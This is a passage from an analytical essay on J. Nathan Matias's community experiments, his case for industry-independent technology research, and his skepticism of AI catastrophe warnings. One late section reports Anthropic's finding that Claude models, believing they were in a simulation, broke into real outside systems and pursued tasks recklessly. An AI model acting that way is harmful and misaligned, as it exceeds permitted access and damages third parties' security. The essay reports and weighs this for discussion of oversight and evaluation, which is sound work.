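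Matias warned that other communities might get different results and invited them to repeat the study. A later experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people a simulated social media feed and tested seven kinds of message, including reminders of what others approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. This does not contradict the r/science result, since participants saw the message only once, on entering the feed, and the researchers measured a different outcome. On r/science, the message appeared above the discussion and came from moderators known to delete comments. A forum with weaker enforcement might benefit much less from posting its rules.

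### Fact-checking and the ranking algorithm

The second experiment was on r/worldnews, a Reddit forum for news from outside the United States with over 14 million members. Members were posting about 900 articles a day, of which 2.4% came from sites that readers often reported as inaccurate or sensational. The moderators listed these sites, which included the Daily Mail, the Sun and the New York Post. Matias and the moderators considered asking readers to check the articles, but thought this might make matters worse.

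They worried that readers' activity feeds back into Reddit's ranking algorithm. An algorithm that counts comments does not distinguish praise from debunking, so if fact-checkers commented on an article, the algorithm might treat it as popular and show it to more people. Reddit had published code that ranked posts by their age and by upvotes minus downvotes, but this code was incomplete and out of date. The moderators suspected from experience that comments also affected ranking.

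*Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) describes how he tested this. Whenever someone posted an article from a listed site, CivilServant assigned it at random to one of three groups. In the first group, a message at the top of the discussion asked readers to look for further evidence and post links to it. In the second, the message also suggested voting down poor articles. The third group had no message. Reddit changed its ranking algorithm shortly after the experiment began, so Matias analyzed only the 1,104 discussions from December 7, 2016, to February 15, 2017.

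Both messages made comments more likely to include a link to evidence (p = 0.003 for the fact-checking message and p = 0.032 for the one that also mentioned voting). Matias estimates that on a forum receiving 494 comments a day on such articles, the fact-checking message could lead 27 more of them to include a link. He did not check the quality of the links. The estimate seems to assume that the message would not reduce commenting, but it may have. Discussions with the fact-checking message averaged 12 comments, compared with 61 in the group without a message, so the total number of links may not have risen even though the share of comments with links did.

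The effect on the algorithm is less certain. Matias's preregistered main test compared the highest rank that articles in each group reached within seven hours, and it found no statistically significant difference. He thinks the test failed because articles from all three groups competed in the same ranking, where pushing one down moves another up.

He then tried an analysis he had not planned. For 516 articles, he had recorded the top 300 positions every four minutes, so he could compare the groups at 105 moments and adjust for how many other articles in the ranking carried a message. The effect peaked shortly after the first hour, when the fact-checking message had lowered articles by an average of 25 places. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size could put an article out of most readers' sight.

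This finding is promising but needs repeating. Matias turned to the second analysis after the first had found nothing, and 25 places is the largest of 105 estimates. The models also adjust for whether moderators had removed the article by then, which the message itself could have affected. Matias believes the messages influenced the ranking partly by lowering articles' vote scores. Both messages lowered scores, but the one that asked for downvotes had no discernible effect on rank. He could not explain this because he could not see individual votes or the inside of the algorithm.

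Even with these doubts, the experiment shows why a forum should measure changes in the ranking as well as readers' behavior. Matias and the moderators knew the forum well and had predicted that fact-checking would promote unreliable articles, but they found no sign of it. A survey of readers would not have settled the question because it would not have recorded the ranking. A laboratory test of Reddit's code would not have settled it either, because someone would have had to guess how millions of readers would vote. The experiment illustrates the argument in his *Nature* essay of the same year that people and algorithms need to be studied together.

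The study's results are also hard to generalize, as Matias acknowledges. On a platform whose algorithm gives more weight to comments, the same message might cause false stories to spread further. People trying to promote false stories could also change their tactics once they knew about the study. Reddit changed its algorithm in the middle of the experiment, which shows how quickly such results can become outdated. Nieman Lab (2017) reported the first results within weeks of the experiment's end, using Matias's term for the method, an "AI nudge". The peer-reviewed paper appeared more than six years later.

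Another objection is that fact-checking may not help the people who do it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* compared people who were encouraged to search online for information about news articles with people who were not, and found that searching can make people more likely to believe a false article. Matias did not measure belief, so his message could have reduced an article's audience while leaving some of the people who checked it more convinced that it was true.

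### Thanks and welcomes on Wikipedia

In 2018, Matias began using the method on Wikipedia with a $233,000 grant, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation lists as *Software for Participatory Randomized Trials with Wikimedia Communities*. Wikipedia has a button for privately thanking another editor, and its volunteers wanted to know whether thanks keep people contributing.

The team identified 15,558 editors of the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias and randomly chose half of them as candidates for thanks. Volunteers looked at these editors' contributions and decided whether to thank them. Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn't just for Turkey Day* (2020) reports that the share of editors still active after two weeks rose by 2 percentage points on average, and from 11% to 13% on Arabic Wikipedia. Editors in the chosen half also sent 43% more thanks to others, but the researchers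 found no effect on how much time people gave to Wikipedia.

That last result changed in March 2026, when the Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* reported new preliminary results in which people who received thanks did spend more time editing, and sent 61% more thanks. The lab does not explain the difference. It describes the study as still under review, six years after the first preprint, and Matias does not list it among his peer-reviewed papers in *Research Publications*. Both analyses found that thanks lead to more thanks, so that conclusion seems fairly safe, but the effect on editing time is unsettled.

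Two other experiments on Wikipedia found no clear benefit. In one, the team asked experienced editors either to thank four people or to carry on with routine work. Bayer (2020) reports in *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia* that sending thanks had no detectable effect on how active these editors were (p = 0.74), and that the evidence that it made them feel better about their contributions was too weak to rely on (p = 0.065). In the other, the lab tested welcome messages for newcomers to French Wikipedia, which did not increase retention, according to The Signpost (2021). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later had more success by giving newcomers suggested tasks, perhaps because a friendly message does little for someone who does not know what to do next.

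### The Upworthy archive

Matias has also worked on experiments that he did not run. Upworthy, an American media company, became known in the 2010s for testing several headlines for each article on randomly chosen readers and keeping the one that got the most clicks. Companies rarely release the results of such tests, known as A/B tests. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published 32,487 of Upworthy's tests for other scientists to use.

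Part of the archive was faulty. In 2023 a scholar noticed that some tests had not shown the headlines to similar numbers of people, which can mean that the assignment was not random. Matias (2024) traced the likely cause to a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic. The cache probably stored a page with one headline and showed it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with the next headline. Readers at different times of day would then have seen different headlines, so a headline could appear to do better only because of when it was shown.

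The problem probably affected tests between June 25, 2013, and January 10, 2014. In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues counted 7,004 such tests, or 22% of the total. They marked these tests in the data and advised against using them to study cause and effect. They also contacted seven teams that had published causal research based on the archive. The teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially, including the finding that negative words in headlines attract more readers.

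The archive remained useful despite the fault partly because it is so large. As Matias says, a pattern that holds across more than 25,000 tests is unlikely to disappear when researchers drop a few thousand. Before publishing, his team had interviewed Upworthy's engineers, read the code and run simulations. They missed the problem because the cache belonged to another company and left no trace in Upworthy's code.

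### Experiments without prior consent

Researchers normally explain a study to people and ask for their agreement before including them, but MIT's ethics board waived this requirement for the r/worldnews experiment. There is a practical case for the waiver, since Matias could hardly have asked millions of readers, and asking permission to show them a message about fact-checking would itself have drawn their attention to fact-checking. The risk was also low because moderators routinely post such messages.

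Matias instead sought the community's consent through its unelected moderators. Community members can sometimes stop a study themselves. According to Bayer, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University planned to test how rewards influence Wikipedia editors, but withdrew the project in early 2019 after editors on English Wikipedia resisted it.

Debriefing gives individuals some say after a study ends. Matias explained the r/science study to the forum once it was over, and with the computer scientist Jonathan Zong he developed software to debrief people on a larger scale. They presented an early version, Automated Debriefing, in 2018 and a fuller system, Bartleby, in 2022. Bartleby tells people they were part of a study and lets them withdraw their data. In 2023, the two also published a framework for designing ways to refuse data collection.

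An opt-out of this kind protects people's data better than their choice about taking part, because they can use it only after they have been in the experiment. Researchers also have to reach people to offer it. They can send a notice to an account that posted a comment, but they cannot contact someone who read the message on r/science and decided not to comment.

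## The case for independent research and his views on AI safety

Since at least 2020 Matias has argued that researchers who take money from technology companies risk losing the public's trust. In CAT Lab's *Why We Need Industry-Independent Research on Tech & Society*, he began with a study that had encouraged people to keep eating as much red meat as they liked. The researchers had not mentioned that the beef industry had funded the lead author. Matias observed that even if their science was good, readers now found it much harder to believe. He asked whether research on technology had reached the same point.

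Company money can make a study less useful to the public without changing its results. This claim is more modest than saying that scientists paid by companies reach false conclusions, and easier to defend.

### Why evidence arrives late

Matias developed the argument with Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist who studies technology and young people's mental health. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. An inquest in London attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content, yet scientists still disagree about whether and how digital technologies cause harm. Her father had her phone, but according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, companies took years to give the coroner data about her last months.

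Orben and Matias think the evidence is missing because of a cycle, which the University of Cambridge sets out in its summary of their article:

1. Companies release products to millions of people with little safety testing and leave much of the research to universities and charities.
2. Those scientists have a fraction of the companies' resources and struggle to get their data.
3. They cannot produce good evidence of cause and effect in time. Products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study may be out of date before it appears.
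4. Governments that wait for this evidence cannot regulate, and companies cite its absence as a reason to do nothing.
5. Companies that escape regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

Matias's own work supports the third step. Reddit changed its ranking algorithm during his r/worldnews experiment, and the peer-reviewed paper took six more years. The fourth step is less certain, because governments also fail to act for other reasons. New York, for example, barely enforced its hiring law after passing it, and faster science would not have fixed that.

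To speed up research, Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harm, much as crash reports inform car safety. Reports of severe harm would go onto a "Bad if True" list of unconfirmed harms. Scientists could use the list to choose what to study, and companies could start on safer designs. Entries would move up or down the list, or come off it, as evidence came in. Chemicals regulation already uses similar lists, which rank products by their potential for harm.

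They also propose a standard they call "minimum viable evidence". They argue that scientists now often have to show that a technology causes harm before testing a remedy. Under the new standard, a panel of affected people, members of the public or experts would decide how much evidence was enough to begin testing. The panel would ask for less if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety tests.

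This last rule is partly a penalty, because a company's secrecy does not prove that its product is harmful. But the rule would only make it easier to test a remedy, a much smaller step than banning a product. Early tests can also correct mistaken fears. The r/worldnews moderators expected fact-checking to promote unreliable articles and found no sign that it did.

The registries are a weaker idea. People report the harms they notice, and news coverage affects what they notice, so a rare but famous problem could outrank a common one that nobody recognizes. A company could also lose customers over an unconfirmed entry. Matias accepts that people can be wrong about what hurt them. His *Sitemap*, an index of his writing, lists a post on how science can save lives by overturning well-meaning assumptions about the causes of harm.

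### What the public can add

Matias wrote his main defense of public involvement with Megan Price, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to investigate human rights violations. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price recalls that at a 2023 MacArthur Foundation gathering in New Mexico, she and Matias realized that they kept meeting scientists who thought involving the public was ethical but feared it would make the science worse.

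Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, reply that it can make the science better. They identify five areas where it can help, which HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) summarizes:

| Area | What the public can contribute |
|---|---|
| Equipoise | People who disagree or are unsure commit to a shared test and accept its outcome |
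| Measurement | They notice when a number fails to capture what matters |
| Explanation | They help work out why a system produced a result |
| Inference | They help correct predictions that repeat bias in the data |
| Interpretation | They help work out what the findings mean |

An evaluator might treat falling healthcare costs as a sign of better health, but costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor. Patients and clinicians are well placed to point this out.

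Price's main example comes from Chicago, where the police had to report on complaints against officers but for a long time published only their own summaries. In 2020, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a journalism nonprofit, a judge ordered them to release the complaints themselves. Hundreds of volunteers read and categorized complaints, and researchers used their categories to train a machine learning model that sorted the rest. The project found that the police had often played down what people reported, for example by labeling some complaints as improper searches when volunteers classed them as sexual assault. Volunteers also noticed how often people complained that the police had not responded to missing persons reports. Two of the researchers investigated further and won a Pulitzer Prize.

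The Chicago project shows that outsiders can correct an official measure, but nobody tested whether paid researchers would have done just as well with the same documents. The missing persons investigation is better evidence of what the public adds, because the volunteers raised the issue themselves. Matias and Price also drew several of their examples from their own work. They make a good case that public involvement can improve research, but Price's title, "The Data are Clear", overstates the evidence if it means that involvement usually improves research.

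Matias and Price do not expect evaluations to end every dispute. In a passage in Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025), they borrow an idea from scholars of consumer protection and the environment, who describe transparency as a race. Some parties advance science while others try to prevent it, and successful governance comes from an equilibrium between them. Matias and Price are describing how the contest works and do not suggest that both sides have equal merit, though one reader objected that opponents of science deserve no such balance.

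### *Auditing AI*

Matias also wrote *Auditing AI*, an introduction to AI evaluation, with 10 co-authors. MIT Press published it in April 2026. He credits the book on his publications page to the Marquand House Collective, the group's shared name. Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, brought the group together at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include lawyers, journalists and Alondra Nelson, who formerly led the White House science office.

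In his post *Book*, Matias announces the publication and says it is for business and nonprofit leaders, lawyers, officials and journalists who need to know whether software does what they expect. The publication explains what an AI audit is, what work it involves, how to make sense of the results and what actions it makes possible. Those actions matter because an audit may change nothing by itself, as with New York's hiring law.

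The shared name makes it hard to tell who wrote what. Matias's first task at SwiftKey was to work out how to tell when a new version of an AI product was better than the last and when a model had gone wrong in harmful ways, and he had worked on that problem ever since. He compares AI with industrial food production in the 19th century, when shoppers risked being poisoned. Rebuilding trust in food took decades of popular pressure, regulation, business innovation and science, and he hopes people will one day take safe AI for granted too.

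### The coalition and its lawsuit

Researchers outside the companies can lose their access or face retaliation. In August 2021, Facebook took action against Laura Edelson and her colleagues at New York University, who were studying the company's effect on democracy. Matias wrote an open letter supporting them with Rebekah Tromble, a political communication scholar, and Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project. In his March 2025 CV, Matias lists an $86,683 grant that the three held from 2021 to 2023 for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR).

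The founders of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) acknowledge in its *Manifesto* that people benefit greatly from digital communication, but argue that it also harms them and that society needs trustworthy, independent research to reveal and relieve those harms. CITR has pressed the US government to include such research in its national AI program. In 2025 it published a report drawing on surveys, interviews and case studies from six continents. According to the announcement, *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, 60% of researchers face barriers to the data they need. That figure may be too high if researchers who had met barriers were more likely to respond.

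On March 9, 2026, the Knight Institute and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio on behalf of CITR. The suit challenges an immigration policy aimed at foreign researchers, advocates, fact-checkers and people who work on platform safety. According to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the policy lets the government deny or revoke their visas, detain them or deport them because of their work. Matias gave the court a written declaration supporting the suit.

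CITR argues that the policy is too vague and violates the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Part of its case rests on the right of its American members to hear from and work with foreign colleagues. A case based only on the foreign colleagues' rights would be harder to win, because foreigners abroad generally have no constitutional right to enter the United States.

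The government says the policy defends free speech by combating "censorship" of Americans online, and it has reportedly applied the policy to people it considers "complicit". It has asked the court to dismiss the case. The dispute depends largely on how one views research that leads a platform to remove posts. CITR regards that work as protected speech, while the government may regard it as helping to silence other people.

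On July 14, 2026, the court granted CITR's request to suspend the policy while the case continues. The court has not yet made a final ruling on whether the policy is lawful. CITR then asked the judge to clarify the order. The judge granted part of the request and called for more written arguments, which both sides have since filed.

### Who should pay

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI safety and well-being. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) called the offer "grantwashing", meaning that a company spends a token sum on research while withholding what the research needs to succeed. Avriel Epps is a computational social scientist at the University of California, Riverside, who used to work in Matias's lab.

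They made three main criticisms:

- **Size.** OpenAI offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project. The median research grant from the National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918.
- **Data.** OpenAI did not offer records of how its systems work and how people use them, which Matias and Epps thought would help science most.
- **Trust.** In their own research, they had found that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. Courts and policymakers may also doubt those scientists later.

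The argument about data is the strongest, because outside researchers cannot buy those records. Matias and Epps go too far when they say that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. Matias ran his r/science experiment as a doctoral student, before CivilServant's first large grants, and still got a useful answer. A study of suicide risk would cost much more because it needs patients, clinicians and safeguards. But a small grant could pay for a pilot or a review of existing research.

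They wrote that they could not say whether ChatGPT had caused particular deaths, because there was not yet enough scientific evidence and the court cases were still under way.

As an alternative, they took up Nelson's proposal to follow the Human Genome Project, which set aside 3–5% of its annual research budget for independent work on ethical, legal and social questions. The same share of every $1 billion that an AI company spends on research would be $30 million to $50 million, or 15 to 25 times OpenAI's entire offer.

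This plan would still use company money, which Matias thinks damages trust. A bigger grant might not reassure grieving families. At the least, an independent body would have to choose the projects, and companies would probably have to pay whether or not they liked the results. Matias and the legal scholar Jon Penney have made a proposal that deals with this problem better. Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the gap between litigation and science* reports that they want courts to create research funds from future rulings and settlements, which would leave companies no choice about paying. But researchers who hoped for money from the next settlement would have a reason to find harm.

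### Safety, alignment and catastrophe

Matias's *Strange Stability* (August 2026) sets out his doubts about warnings of AI catastrophe. He draws several lessons for AI from a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, which describes Cold War scientists who advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while privately working for weapons makers.

He advises readers to be wary when experts fight over a word that hides more than it explains, as Cold War experts did over "stability". In AI, he suggests, the words might be "safety" or "alignment". Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Industry insiders know that defining these words would let them steer public debate and policy to their advantage. He says that when people claim inside knowledge, the public should ask how they got it and who benefits from what they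 say.

He also thinks experts gain influence when they draw attention away from harms people can already see and toward speculative ones. He wonders whether "well-funded luminaries" who tell apocalyptic stories about future AI are trying to create something like the military-industrial complex, with the same job security.

Matias applies the same suspicion to himself. He writes that when he and other independent scientists call for evaluation of the AI already in use, they "are also making a financial argument". He wants governments, nonprofits, universities and auditing firms to offer stable, middle-class jobs to people who test AI, as they do to people who test medicine, cars and food. He considers such jobs a safeguard against corruption but acknowledges that people like him would benefit.

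In the post, Matias warns about experts' motives. He does not argue that an AI catastrophe is impossible or even unlikely, and motives could not settle that question. Some of Wilson's physicists profited from nuclear weapons, but the weapons could still destroy cities. Matias does not reject the word "safety", which he and Orben use for the harms that products do to their users, but he objects to letting the industry define it.

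People who fear catastrophe can reply that some of their evidence is no longer speculative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The break-ins were far from a catastrophe, but they showed capable systems doing real damage to security that nobody had intended.

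Not everyone who warns of catastrophe wants to be close to the industry. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading labs. Matias's suspicion may fit some of the people who give these warnings, but it fits Bengio poorly.

His position is harder to hold given the *Science* article, in which he and Orben argue that society should not wait for conclusive proof before testing remedies. A catastrophe would certainly be bad if true. He could answer that their list starts from harms people have already reported, while forecasts of extinction start from experts' reasoning. That difference is real, but it matters less after incidents like Anthropic's, and starting from reported harms is little help with a harm that nobody could report afterwards.

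The same incidents support Matias's case for outside testing. Anthropic built the models, ran into the problem and then judged how serious it was. The public would have more reason to trust an account from evaluators whom the company neither paid nor chose, however honest Anthropic's own account is.

### His own independence

Matias has not always met the standard he now sets. He was an intern at Microsoft in 2013 and 2015, although in the second summer he mainly studied Reddit, which Microsoft did not own. The workshop on online harassment that he organized in 2016 is harder to reconcile with that standard. According to his 2018 CV, it brought researchers, advocates and large platforms together to identify and coordinate important research, with funding from Jigsaw. Jigsaw belonged to Google's parent company, which also owned YouTube and so had a direct interest in research on online harassment.

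The advertising audit came two years later, and Google did better in it than Facebook. Nothing suggests that the workshop affected this result, but a skeptic could treat it as Matias treated the red meat study and say that the earlier funding makes it harder to believe.

His funding since then looks different. The March 2025 CV lists these among his larger sources:

| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
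| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1.76 million in three grants | From 2018 |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1.2 million in two grants for the lab | 2020–2025 |
| Ford Foundation | $600,000 in three grants | From 2018 |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | $415,000 in two grants | 2017–2019 |
| Knight Foundation | $250,000 for the lab | 2022–2023 |
| Unrestricted gifts to the lab | $228,000 | From 2017 |

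He also shares a $2.6 million National Science Foundation grant with four other researchers. The CV lists no grants from the large platform or AI companies, which supports his claim to be independent of the industry. Some of the money still came from technology fortunes, as the founding donors of the Ethics and Governance of AI fund included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The CV does not name the donors of the unrestricted gifts.

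Foundations have their own preferences, and Matias is close to some of his funders. The PNAS article began at a MacArthur event, and Price has used it to urge funders to support more work of this kind. The MacArthur Foundation also published a conversation in which Matias and Palfrey, its president, discussed the need for research independent of industry. A scientist in this position has little incentive to look for evidence that community research works badly. Even so, Matias's lab has published disappointing results from the Wikipedia research that Templeton supported.
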